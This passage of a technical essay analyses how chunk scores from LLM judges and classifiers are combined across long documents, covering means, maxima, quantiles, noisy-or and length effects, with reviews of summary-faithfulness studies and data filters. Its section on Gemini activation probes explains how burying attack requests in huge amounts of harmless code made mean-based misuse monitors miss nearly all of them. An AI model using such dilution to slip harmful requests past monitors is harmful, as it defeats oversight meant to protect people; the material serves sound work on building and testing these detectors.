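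Agreement was low for every method. A judge that scored 150 books at random would get a correlation more than 5.5 points from zero about a third of the time, so the results for whole books are hard to distinguish from guessing. The differences between chapter averages and summaries are too small to show which is better. The evidence against the running score is somewhat stronger, since it did worst with all six judges, but they all judged the same 150 books.

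Yang and Jin give several reasons why the running score performed poorly. The judge has to understand the new chapter and also decide how it changes the earlier evaluation, which is particularly hard for weaker models. Inconsistencies build up over many updates. Early assessments also tend to persist. If the judge's assessment of the early chapters was favorable, problems in later ones hardly changed it, and if it was unfavorable, later strengths hardly changed it either. This could also happen with a judge that receives chunks in one conversation and can see its earlier scores.

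Chapter averages give the judge access to every detail, but they are expensive. To reduce random variation, Yang and Jin averaged five rounds of scoring. With GPT-4o, this cost $416 for chapter averages, $499 for running scores and $94 for summaries. Summaries cost less because the model read each book only once and could use the same summary in all five rounds.

The study can't show how much context a chapter needs, because the judge always received a summary of the earlier plot. Readers' ratings are also an unusual target because they reflect taste as well as quality. A strong ending may matter more to a reader than several slow chapters, and a simple average can't capture that.

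Training made a larger difference than the choice between the three methods. Yang and Jin trained Llama 3.1-8B on 176,000 reviews of the 450 books outside the test set. With summaries as input, the model's correlation rose from 12.4 to 27.7, about twice the best result of any untrained judge. The training data and the test used the same kind of ratings, so part of the gain probably comes from fitting the tastes of Goodreads readers.

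## What do the mean, minimum and maximum do to scores as the number of chunks grows?

Long and short documents can get different scores even if the judge treats every chunk alike, because the number of chunks affects the mean, minimum and maximum differently. Most of these effects follow from basic probability.

The calculations use the chunk scores from the invented report. Clean chunks score 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the offending chunk scores 8. The calculations assume a normal distribution and, at first, independent errors, so if chunk 3's score is too high, chunk 4's is no more likely to be too high as well.

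### The mean

The mean score of *n* clean chunks is 2 on average, however many there are. Its standard deviation is 1/√*n*, which is 1 for one chunk, 0.32 for ten and 0.1 for 100. The mean is useful for an average criterion because random errors largely cancel out in a long document.

An offending chunk scores 6 points more than a clean one, so a single offending chunk raises the mean by 6/*n*, where *n* is the number of chunks. In the invented report, which has 10 chunks, it raises the mean from 2 to 2.6. If the same passage were in a document of 100 chunks, the mean would be 2.06.

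The noise also shrinks as documents get longer, but more slowly than the signal. Suppose we choose a separate cut-off for each length so that 1% of clean documents exceed it. If the offending chunk's score also has a standard deviation of 1, the mean would catch almost all offending documents with one chunk, 33% of those with ten chunks and 4% of those with 100. So a better cut-off can't make the mean suitable for a presence criterion.

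The mean can also bias selection with an average criterion, because the scores of short documents vary more. By chance, 2.3% of clean one-chunk documents score above 4, while almost no clean ten-chunk documents do. Keeping only the documents with the highest means therefore selects too many short ones, even though the average score is the same at every length.

### The maximum and the minimum

The maximum keeps the offending chunk's score of 8 whether the document has ten chunks or 100. But it also keeps the judge's largest error on a clean chunk, which is usually bigger with 100 chunks than with ten.

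Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, tabulates how far the highest of *n* normal draws lies above the average on expectation: 1.54 standard deviations for ten draws and 2.51 for 100. Under the maximum, a clean document's expected score is therefore 2 with one chunk, about 3.5 with ten and about 4.5 with 100. The score keeps rising more and more slowly as chunks are added, and would be about 5.2 with 1,000.

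The minimum falls as the number of chunks grows. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives the average distance between the lowest and highest draws from a normal distribution as 3.08 standard deviations for ten draws and 5.02 for 100. Half of that distance lies below the average because the distribution is symmetric. If a judge's ratings of the writing quality of each chunk average 7 with a standard deviation of one point, the minimum will be about 5.5 for a document of ten chunks and 4.5 for one of 100, even though both are equally well written.

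The minimum makes sense when a low score signals the problem and one bad chunk should be enough to flag the document, as with the garbled PDFs in FinePDFs. It would be a bad choice for a severity score, where a higher score is worse, because one clean chunk would give the whole document a low score.

Real scores aren't exactly normal. Many judges give whole numbers on a short scale, so the maximum can't rise past the top of it. Rare but large errors, such as the 4 out of 5 for the article about sunglasses, can make the maximum rise faster than it does in these figures.

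### False alarms and real finds

It is often easier to think about flags than about scores. Suppose the judge wrongly flags a clean chunk with probability *p*, and one flagged chunk is enough to flag the document. The document stays unflagged only if all *n* chunks do, which has probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of a false alarm for the document is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 1%, this is 1% for one chunk, 9.6% for ten and 63% for 100. The formula works for any score distribution, as long as the errors are independent.

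Smaller chunks also increase *n*. The toxicity filter in Data Prep Kit's *Hate, Abuse, and Profanity (HAP) Annotation* scores each sentence and gives the document the highest sentence score. Even if the classifier wrongly flagged only one clean sentence in a thousand, a clean document of about 800 sentences, the length of the invented report, would have a 55% chance of a false alarm.

A test on short texts won't show how taking the maximum affects scores as the number of chunks grows. *Gate AI* (2026), which evaluates a classifier for attacks on language models, compares the highest chunk probability with one fixed threshold. Every prompt in its evaluation fitted into a single chunk, so the false-positive rate it measured applies only to prompts of that length. The same pipeline also scores longer prompts in production.

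Some of the rise with length is real, because a longer text is more likely to contain an offending passage. Suppose one chunk in 1,000 contains such a passage, and the judge flags 90% of these chunks and 1% of the others.

| Chunks | Documents with an offending passage | Clean documents flagged | All documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.4% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 67% |

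The second column shows the rise that a presence criterion should produce, and the third shows the length confound. Correcting scores so that every length has the same share of flagged documents would remove both, which would be wrong for a presence criterion.

Checking a sample of flagged documents wouldn't expose the confound either. In this example, 8% of the flagged one-chunk documents contain an offending passage, compared with 14% of the flagged 100-chunk documents. The filter looks slightly more precise on long documents, even though it throws away almost two thirds of the clean ones. To notice the problem, one has to count how many clean documents the filter flags at each length.

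### Errors that chunks share

A judge's errors on chunks of the same document are seldom fully independent. If a judge overestimates the risk of virology text, it will probably score every chunk of a virology textbook too high. The same can happen with an unusual writing style or a language the judge handles badly.

One can model this by splitting each error into a part shared by all chunks of the document and a part specific to the chunk. If the shared part accounts for a fraction *ρ* of the variance, the chunk-specific part has a standard deviation of √(1 − *ρ*). *Sharp threshold for alignment of graph databases with Gaussian weights* (2020) uses this split in a proof about the maximum of correlated normal variables. The shared part moves all chunk scores up or down together, so only the chunk-specific part makes the maximum grow with *n*.

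| | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum, 10 clean chunks | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Expected maximum, 100 clean chunks | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| False alarms at *p* = 1%, 10 chunks | 9.6% | 7% |
| False alarms at *p* = 1%, 100 chunks | 63% | 23% |
| Standard deviation of the mean, 100 chunks | 0.10 | 0.71 |

Shared errors therefore weaken the effect of length on the maximum. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) points out that, for large numbers of normal variables, the expected maximum is highest when the variables are independent. So if the scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the 3.5 and 4.5 above are close to an upper limit.

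Errors shared across chunks limit the precision of the mean. If each chunk's error has variance 1 and any two errors have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the mean over *n* chunks is *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*, which never falls below *ρ*. With *ρ* = 0.5, the mean has a standard deviation of about 0.7 even for a document with thousands of chunks, so it is less precise than the number of chunks suggests. Scoring each chunk several times doesn't reduce the shared error, because a judge biased against virology will show that bias every time.

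### A test with very long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tests how several aggregation rules behave when input length varies greatly. Its classifiers are probes, small models that detect requests for help with cyberattacks by reading the internal activations of a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each probe calculates a value for every token and combines the values into one score, so each token acts as a very small chunk.

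The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and set the thresholds on short prompts too. They then tested the probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made the harmless long prompts by adding large amounts of program code to ordinary coding requests from the short test set. They made the long attacks in a similar way from a separate set of harmful requests.

| Aggregation rule | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
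|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 14% | 99% |
| Weighted average with learned weights | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10% | 88% |
| Same, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9% | 1% |
| Sum of several maxima | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Sum of 20 maxima | 1.1% | 82% | 10% | 0% |
| Maximum of rolling averages | 0.7% | 1.2% | 9% | 3% |

*Results of Kramár and colleagues, rounded.*

The mean missed nearly all long attacks, as expected when a short request is surrounded by hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code. The probe with 20 maxima calculates 20 values for each token, takes the maximum of each over the whole prompt, and adds up the maxima. It caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Each maximum can rise as the prompt gets longer, so the sum can rise a lot.

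The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages the values in a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) had introduced this rule for probes as "max of rolling means". Averaging smooths out isolated errors without diluting a harmful request, which is usually longer than ten tokens and so fills the window.

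Rolling averages work when the pieces are smaller than the passage one is looking for, so they are less useful for a document in chunks of 2,000 tokens. A window of two chunks would lower the noise to 0.71 standard deviations, but it would also halve the excess score of the invented report's single offending chunk.

Training on long prompts fixed the weighted average, but Kramár and colleagues report that it made training 22 times as expensive. The exact percentages aren't a reliable forecast for LLM judges, because few documents have 900,000 tokens and results for some of the probes based on maxima varied widely between training runs. But the directions of the errors match the calculations for the mean and the maximum.

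### The Deep Ignorance filter

The filter from *Deep Ignorance*, which removed text on hazardous biology from a training set, combines two rules that both depend on length.

In the first stage, O'Brien and colleagues searched each document for 6,178 technical terms that Llama 3.3 70B had extracted from scientific papers related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training set without further checks. The rest went to the second stage. They made up 8.42% of the data for the main stage of training and 9.36% of the data for a shorter, later stage.

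The second stage used a student classifier based on ModernBERT-Large and trained on 198,184 documents. Llama 3.3 70B, acting as a judge, labeled about 30% of these. The rest were mainly expert-sorted papers and versions of those papers rewritten as lectures, articles or exams. O'Brien and colleagues split documents longer than ModernBERT's 8,192-token window into chunks and removed a document if any chunk scored above 0.0105.

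This threshold is very low for a score between 0 and 1. The researchers chose it because it removed about 5% of the data for the later stage of training, and they preferred removing too much to missing hazardous text. When they raised the threshold to 0.5, the filter removed only 2.02% of that data.

In the formula for false alarms, *p* is the share of harmless chunks that score above the threshold of 0.0105. The threshold itself is a score, so it can't be used as *p*. O'Brien and colleagues don't report the share of harmless chunks above it, but they acknowledge that their filters probably have high false-positive rates.

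A filter that flags a document when any chunk scores above a fixed threshold is applying that threshold to the maximum chunk score. If 5% of harmless chunks scored above the threshold, the filter would flag 5% of harmless documents with one chunk, 14% of those with three chunks (20,000 tokens) and 49% of those with 13 (100,000 tokens).

The two-term rule also depends on length. Suppose a harmless document contains one listed term per 10,000 tokens on average, scattered at random. A document of *L* tokens then contains *μ* = *L*/10,000 terms on average, and the Poisson distribution gives the probability of two or more as

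1 − e^(−*μ*) (1 + *μ*)

For short documents this is close to *μ*²/2, so doubling the length makes escalation almost four times as likely. Requiring two terms instead of one protects short documents well but does little for book-length ones.

| Length in tokens | Two or more listed terms | At least one chunk above 0.0105 | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 0.02% |
| 5,000 | 9% | 5% | 0.5% |
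| 20,000 | 59% | 14% | 8% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 49% | 49% |

*Harmless documents under the invented rates of one term per 10,000 tokens and 5% of chunks, treating the two stages as independent.*

Under these rules and invented rates, a harmless document of 20,000 tokens is hundreds of times as likely to be removed as one of 1,000. O'Brien and colleagues didn't report a length effect or break down their removals by length, so the actual size of any such effect is unknown.

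The effect may be smaller in practice. Technical terms cluster by topic, so a long novel may contain none while a one-paragraph virology abstract contains several. Most of the documents removed in the later stage of training came from a collection of scientific papers, and two random examples that the researchers print from this source are both abstracts. Most documents are also too short for the any-chunk rule to have much effect, since the main training set averages about 1,200 tokens per document.

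The filter worked as intended. Models trained on filtered data knew much less about the hazardous topics, and with two-stage filtering throughout, their average score on four general benchmarks was 57.4%, compared with 56.1% without filtering. Losing some harmless long documents apparently did little harm. The loss would matter more if someone used the same rules to estimate how common hazardous text is in books and web pages, because the estimate for books would be too high.

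Requiring the two terms to occur within, for example, 500 tokens of each other would reduce the effect of document length on the first stage. Dividing the number of terms by the document's length would reduce it more, but the first stage could then miss a short hazardous passage in a long book.

### Rules between the mean and the maximum

Several rules are meant to keep some of the maximum's sensitivity with less of its drift. The table shows their scores for clean documents and for documents with one offending chunk that scores 8.

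| Rule | Clean, 1 chunk | Clean, 10 chunks | Clean, 100 chunks | One offending chunk in 10 | One offending chunk in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Maximum | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Mean of the top three | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| 90th percentile | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Log-mean-exp | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Log-sum-exp | 2.0 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 8.3 |

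*Approximate expected scores with independent errors. The last two rules use r = 1.*

The **top-*k* mean** averages the *k* highest chunk scores. With *k* = 3, a single false alarm affects the score less than under the maximum, but so does a single offending chunk, so the rule works better when offending material fills several chunks. The score still rises with the number of chunks, because the second and third highest of 100 scores are also higher than the second and third highest of ten. If the rule averaged the top 10% of chunks instead, a clean document would score about 3.5 with ten chunks and 3.7 with 100, but one offending chunk in 100 would raise the score by only about half a point.

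A high quantile such as the 90th percentile, the score that a tenth of the chunks exceed, hardly changes with length once there are enough chunks. But a single offending chunk in a long document barely affects it, so it suits a criterion such as "repeatedly promotes hatred" better than "contains hate speech".

Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, found a similar trade-off when deciding whether a small model's answer was so uncertain that a larger model should take over. The small model assigns a probability to each token of its answer, and these have to be combined into one measure of confidence. Summing the log probabilities made long answers look too uncertain, and averaging them could overcorrect and make short answers look too uncertain. Quantiles did better, but no single quantile worked best on every dataset. A separate small model trained to combine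 several quantiles gave the most consistent results, which suggests that someone with enough labelled documents could learn the aggregation rule instead of choosing it.

**Log-mean-exp and log-sum-exp.** These rules give high scores extra weight by using exponentials. For chunk scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ they are

log-mean-exp = (1/*r*) log[(1/*n*) Σ exp(*r* *s*ᵢ)]

log-sum-exp = (1/*r*) log[Σ exp(*r* *s*ᵢ)]

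The number *r* controls how much extra weight high scores receive. Log-mean-exp is close to the maximum when *r* is large and close to the mean when *r* is small (*Revisiting Multiple Instance Neural Networks*, 2016). That paper and *Weakly Supervised Medical Diagnosis and Localization from Multiple Resolutions* (2018) both call the formula "log-sum-exp" even though it contains the factor 1/*n*, so it is safer to check the formula than to rely on the name.

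Log-sum-exp scores a document exactly log(*n*)/*r* higher than log-mean-exp does. The two formulas rank documents with the same number of chunks identically, so a test on documents of equal length can't distinguish them. With *r* = 1, the difference is 2.3 points for a document of ten chunks and 4.6 points for one of 100, and log-sum-exp gives a clean document of 100 chunks a score of 7.1. Log-mean-exp scores for clean documents barely change with length, but the formula dilutes the offending chunk, so the score of the document containing it falls from 5.7 with ten chunks to 3.7 with 100.

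### Noisy-or

If the judge returns probabilities, one can calculate the probability that at least one chunk meets the criterion. For chunk probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ this is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

This rule is called noisy-or. It has the same form as the formula for false alarms, but here each *p* is the judge's estimate for one chunk. If those estimates were accurate and the chunks were independent, noisy-or would be the ideal rule for a presence criterion, and longer documents would score higher only because they are more likely to contain the feature.

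Small errors in the estimates add up, however. Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, trained speech recognition models with both rules. In one recording, the noisy-or model gave one speech sound a probability of about 0.02 at each of 130 steps. It did not locate the sound at any step, but noisy-or combined these values into a probability of 0.93 for the whole recording. If a judge gave every clean chunk a probability of 0.02, noisy-or would produce 0.18 for ten chunks and 0.87 for 100.

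Noisy-or also counts a shared error once for every piece it affects. Wang and colleagues describe a false alarm that lasted seven consecutive steps, which noisy-or treats as seven separate pieces of evidence. Overlapping chunks would cause the same problem in text, because a harmless passage that looks suspicious could appear in two of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that noisy-or is limited to small numbers of pieces because it adds up many small probabilities.

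*An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025) uses noisy-or to decide whether a scientific paper meets the criteria for inclusion in a review. It can apply the formula to only the highest-scoring chunks, which limits how much small probabilities add up. If it uses the top three chunks and each scores 0.02, the result is 6% however long the paper is. However, it can then no longer recognise a document with weak evidence in many places, and the top three scores still tend to be higher in longer papers.

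### A threshold that depends on the number of chunks

One can also keep the maximum and make the threshold stricter for longer documents. To flag a fraction *α* of clean documents at every length, the judge may flag only this fraction of clean chunks:

*p* = 1 − (1 − *α*)^(1/*n*)

Statisticians call this the Šidák correction. For *α* = 1%, *p* must be 1% with one chunk, 0.1% with ten and 0.01% with 100. For the invented report's scores, the threshold rises from 4.3 to 5.1 and then to 5.7.

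If an offending chunk scores around 8, with a standard deviation of 1, the rule still catches it 99% of the time among 100 chunks. It misses milder passages more often. If the offending chunk scores 5 on average, the rule flags 75% of such documents with one chunk, 47% with ten and 24% with 100. A long document can therefore go unflagged with a passage that would get a short one flagged. This loss of sensitivity comes from protecting clean long documents from false flags, and it is much smaller than the loss from using the mean.

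The formula is exact when errors are independent, but stricter than necessary if chunks share errors in the way described above. A bigger practical difficulty is that finding the score that only 0.01% of clean chunks exceed requires tens of thousands of clean chunks. A judge that gives whole numbers from 0 to 5 may not have such a threshold. If it gives one clean chunk in 1,000 a 5, no available cut-off will keep false alarms at 1% for documents of 100 chunks.

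Choosing the threshold from the scores of whole documents is often easier. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) takes the maximum over chunks of 128 tokens and adjusts each threshold so that it flags at most 5% of 208 background documents. This accounts for the number of chunks and any errors they share, but only for documents similar in length to the background documents. Covering a wide range of lengths would require a set of clean documents and a separate threshold for each length group.

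In that paper, the effects of switching to this scoring varied widely between methods. For one method, the share of real cases detected fell by 31 percentage points on one of the features tested, while two other methods made the same decisions as before. The switch changed how scores were combined and also made the cut-offs stricter, so it's unclear how much of the loss came from each change.

### A fixed number of chunks

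The maximum tends to rise with length because longer documents get more draws, so giving every document the same number of draws removes the effect. If the judge scores five random chunks of each document and keeps the highest score, a clean document scores about 3.2 on average, whether it has ten chunks or 100. With *p* = 1%, the false-alarm rate is always 4.9%. Under the FinePDFs policy, long texts get two draws and short ones get one. With the scores used here, that difference alone would raise a long text's expected score by 0.56 points.

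As with truncation, a sample of five chunks leaves most of a long document unread. If a document has a single offending chunk, the sample has a 50% chance of including it when there are ten chunks, but only a 5% chance when there are 100. If the number of offending chunks grows in proportion to length, the chance of including at least one falls only from 50% (one in ten) to 42% (ten in 100). A fixed sample is therefore a fair way to compare how densely books and web pages contain offending material, but a poor way to check that a particular book contains none.

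## Which way of combining chunk scores agrees best with human judgment?

We can use probability to work out how each rule responds to length and noise, but not which rule best matches the judgment of someone who has read the whole text. The most direct evidence on that comes from research on summaries, where a judge decides whether a long source supports each sentence of a summary.

### A test on eight sets of summaries

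Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, collected eight datasets in which people had checked summaries for errors. The datasets contain 1,020 summaries in total, covering news articles, meetings, government reports, scientific papers and short stories. The average source length in each dataset ranges from about 770 to 7,640 words, or very roughly 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, so most sources are much shorter than the invented report.

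The judge received a source and one sentence of the summary, and answered yes or no to whether the source stated or implied that sentence. In one condition it received the complete source. In the others it received one part at a time, such as one news article from a group or one section of a paper, and the researchers combined the answers by taking the minimum, mean or maximum. They then averaged the results across the summary's sentences.

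The judges were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-8B and MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to check claims against sources. The table gives each judge's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful summaries it accepts and the share of flawed summaries it rejects. Random guessing scores 50% on this measure.

| Judge | Datasets | Full text | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
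| GPT-4o | all eight | 64.1 | 57.8 | 59.9 | 63.3 |
| GPT-4o | five with separate parts | 62.1 | 52.2 | 55.5 | 61.0 |
| MiniCheck | all eight | – | 56.5 | 58.1 | 63.3 |
| MiniCheck | five with separate parts | – | 51.7 | 54.1 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | all eight | 57.0 | 57.9 | 58.7 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | five with separate parts | 55.3 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 51.2 |

*Balanced accuracy in percent, averaged over datasets.*

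Three of the datasets don't divide their sources into parts, so the three rules give the same results on them. On the other five, the maximum was clearly the best rule for GPT-4o and MiniCheck, and the minimum was hardly better than guessing. For Llama, the weakest judge, the maximum was the worst rule.

The maximum's average advantage does not hold on every dataset. With GPT-4o, the mean did slightly better than the maximum on the two largest of the five datasets. The maximum's biggest gains came from sets of 40 and 90 summaries, which count as much in the average as the largest set, with 377. Average agreement was also modest. The best figure in the table, 64.1%, is only about 14 points above guessing.

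### Full text against separate parts

GPT-4o did about as well with the full text as with the maximum over parts. The gap is 0.8 points in the paper's results table but 0.3 in its body text.

Even the 0.8-point gap is too small to interpret. On the three datasets without separate parts, the judge should receive the same source in both conditions, yet the results differ by 1.6 to 3.9 points. Something other than splitting, such as random variation between runs, must have caused those differences, and it could also have caused the 0.8-point gap.

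Wan and colleagues also tested whether the order of the parts affects a judge that receives all of them at once. They ranked the parts by similarity to the summary and placed the most relevant ones at the beginning, middle or end.

| Dataset | Original order | Relevant parts first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 57.6 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 57.0 |
| ChemSumm (chemistry papers) | 63.4 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 59.7 |
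| PubMed (medical papers) | 80.1 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.5 |
| MultiNews (news) | 52.2 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| DiverseSumm (news) | 57.4 | 55.0 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

*Balanced accuracy of GPT-4o with the full text, in percent.*

Accuracy shifted by up to 7.8 points. The result is cleanest on the two news datasets, because their articles were in no meaningful order, whereas rearranging the sections of a paper also makes it harder to follow. The evidence is thin for Wan and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4o has trouble with the middle. Averaged over the five datasets, accuracy was 61.7% with the relevant parts in the middle and about 63% with them at either end, and on PubMed accuracy was higher with them in the middle than in the original order.

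Still, a judge whose accuracy depends on the order of unrelated articles is hard to trust. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend judging each part separately and keeping the highest score, which doesn't depend on the order of the parts. With GPT-4o, judging the parts separately cost about $80, compared with $37 for judging the full text.

The tests of where to split a source are less informative. MiniCheck normally cuts the source into fixed-length pieces. Splitting at natural boundaries instead raised its accuracy by 1.0 point when both results used the mean of the summary's sentence scores. The paper reports a gain of 3.7 points, but that compares a result using the maximum sentence score with one using the mean.

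For GPT-4o, the researchers tried several fixed sizes on six of the datasets. Accuracy was 59.6% with chunks of 1,024 tokens, 53.7% with 2,048, 49.6% with 4,096 and 51.0% with 8,192, compared with 59.4% for the full text. This looks like a strong case for small chunks, but the meeting transcripts in one dataset average only about 1,250 words. Nearly all of them should fit into a single chunk of 8,192 tokens, which makes that condition almost the same as the full text. Yet accuracy on these transcripts was 50.0% in one condition and 64.3% in the other. Splitting can't explain such a drop, so the experiment is a poor guide to chunk size. (The row for natural boundaries in the same table, with an average of 52.8%, repeats Llama's results. GPT-4o's own results average 58.3%.)

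These results are for judges from 2024. Later work still uses the maximum chunk score, but apparently no one has published a repeat of the full comparison with judges from 2026. A newer judge may well do better with the full text, which would turn the near-tie into a clear win for not splitting.

### Matching the rule to the criterion

The maximum does well here because a single section of the source can be enough to support a sentence. Suppose a summary says that a trial enrolled 212 patients, and one of the paper's six sections gives that number. An accurate judge answers yes for that section and no for the other five. The maximum is 1, the mean is 0.17 and the minimum is 0. If the number is invented, all three are 0.

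The minimum is therefore the same for the true sentence and the invented one. The mean separates them only if the cut-off is very low, because the single yes is averaged with many noes.

"The source supports this sentence" is a presence criterion, since one passage is enough. The same reasoning gives a rule for other criteria.

| The document meets the criterion if | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
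| any passage meets it | maximum | contains instructions for making a nerve agent |
| all passages meet it | minimum | is suitable for children throughout |
| the text meets it on the whole | length-weighted mean | is mostly hostile to AI |

As with the garbled PDFs, the right way to combine chunk scores depends on the direction of the scale. For the criterion "contains nothing hateful", the document's score should be the lowest chunk score if a high score means a clean passage, and the highest if a high score means a hateful one.

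A length-weighted mean multiplies each chunk's score by the chunk's length, adds up the results and divides by the total length. If a book has a hostile foreword of 2,000 tokens that scores 8 and a friendly main text of 8,000 tokens that scores 2, the plain mean is 5 and the weighted mean is 3.2. The two means are equal when all chunks are the same length, so the difference matters mainly when the chunks are chapters or the last chunk is short.

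This rule follows from the wording of the criteria, and the experiments support some parts of it better than others. The results for GPT-4o and MiniCheck are decent evidence for using the maximum chunk score when a criterion contains "any". Neither Wan and colleagues nor the earlier work on summaries tested a length-weighted mean. The closest evidence comes from novels, where averaged chapter scores agreed only weakly with readers' ratings.

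### How the maximum became the usual choice

Taking the highest chunk score was already common in web search, where documents are often too long for the model that ranks them. In *Deeper Text Understanding for IR with Contextual Neural Language Modeling*, Dai and Callan (2019) split documents into overlapping 150-word passages and used BERT, an early transformer, to score how well each passage answered a query. They ranked the documents in three ways, using the first passage's score, the highest score or the sum of all scores.

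| Score used | News, keywords | News, full question | Web pages, keywords | Web pages, full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First passage | 0.444 | 0.491 | 0.286 | 0.272 |
| Highest | 0.469 | 0.529 | 0.293 | 0.262 |
| Sum | 0.467 | 0.524 | 0.289 | 0.261 |

*Agreement of the top 20 results with human relevance ratings, where 1 is perfect.*

Taking the highest chunk score worked best in three of four cases, though it never beat the sum by much. In the fourth, web pages with full questions, the score of the first passage alone did better than either. This fits with what Boytsov and colleagues later found, that the relevant passage usually comes early on a web page. When the decisive passage is nearly always at the start, including the later passages in the maximum adds more noise than information.

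*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) applied the maximum to checking summaries. Its judge, a small model, estimated the probability that each summary sentence followed from each source sentence. The highest of these probabilities is the summary sentence's score. In the paper's example, the three summary sentences scored 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the third is almost certainly unsupported. The score for the whole summary is the average, 0.67.

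They also tried all nine combinations of the three rules on six datasets of news summaries.

| Rule for the source's sentences | Minimum over the summary | Mean over the summary | Maximum over the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 53.1 | 55.7 | 57.4 |
| Mean | 60.5 | 62.8 | 62.0 |
| Maximum | 68.8 | 72.1 | 69.1 |

*Balanced accuracy in percent.*

Taking the maximum over the source worked best in every column, beating the mean by 7 to 9 points. This advantage is larger and more consistent than in the newer study, perhaps because a sentence is a much smaller share of an article than a section is of a paper.

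Researchers still use the maximum in both search and summary evaluation. In search, *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores each document by its best chunk, cites Dai and Callan for the practice and calls it widely used. For summaries, *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (2025) describes a method that takes the maximum over source chunks and the unweighted mean over summary sentences. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) retrieves the source sentences most similar to a claim, adds some surrounding text to each, and keeps the highest score.

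The most recent example is HallDetect, which detects unsupported statements and is described in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026). It divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks, which gives 31 overlapping pieces. For each claim, it finds the strongest support and the strongest contradiction in any piece, then subtracts the second from the first. Because the number of pieces is capped, a longer source doesn't add more scores to take the maximum over. Oukelmoun and colleagues didn't compare taking the maximum with other ways of combining scores.

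### Noisy judges

After taking the maximum over the source, taking the mean over the summary worked better than taking the minimum in both studies. By the rule above, one should take the minimum, because a summary is faithful only if the source supports all of its sentences. In SummaC, the mean reached 72.1% and the minimum 68.8%. The newer study found smaller gaps, with 63.3% for the mean and 62.5% for the minimum using GPT-4o, and 63.3% and 62.3% using MiniCheck.

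The minimum performs poorly because a single mistakenly low score determines the result. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of supported sentences and correctly rejects 80% of unsupported ones. A faithful summary of seven sentences then has only a 48% chance of passing under the minimum, which requires the judge to accept every sentence. If five accepted sentences are enough, as with an average and a cut-off, the chance rises to 97%. But a seven-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence then passes 91% of the time, compared with 11% under the minimum.

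So the mean should do better when flawed summaries contain several bad sentences, and the minimum when they contain just one. The results do vary a lot between datasets. Switching GPT-4o from the mean to the minimum raised its accuracy on ArXiv from 55.6% to 68.8% and lowered it on MultiNews from 60.0% to 44.6%. The minimum did better on three datasets, worse on three and the same on two.

A strict "all" rule can flag many sound summaries. HallDetect, which uses such a rule, flags a summary if any claim is contradicted at least as strongly as it is supported. On one set of news summaries, it caught 96% to 100% of the flawed ones, but only 58% to 64% of the summaries it flagged were flawed. On dialogue summaries, only about 21% of those it flagged were flawed.

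Errors on individual claims can also add up to make a judge too lenient on whole responses. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, counted a response as supported only if all its claims were. On one dataset, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 percentage points and the share of unsupported responses by up to 29.8 points.

The maximum has the opposite weakness, because one wrong yes is enough to accept an unsupported sentence. A judge that wrongly finds support in 10% of sections will accept an invented sentence about a 15-section paper 79% of the time. This could explain why Llama, with the maximum, scored 50.0% on ArXiv and ChemSumm, which is what a judge gets by giving every summary the same verdict.

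Laban and colleagues also considered the maximum too sensitive to outliers. They trained a small additional model that uses the full distribution of support scores for each summary sentence, sorted into 50 bins. Compared with taking the maximum, this raised average accuracy across six datasets from 72.1% to 74.4%, but accuracy on one of them fell from 70.4% to 64.7%.

### When no single chunk is enough

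Taking the highest chunk score assumes that at least one chunk contains all the evidence. Godbole and Jia tested what happens when none does by running the same MiniCheck model on full documents and on 500-token chunks, again keeping the highest score. The chunked version accepted claims 6% less often on average, rejecting more unsupported claims but also more supported ones.

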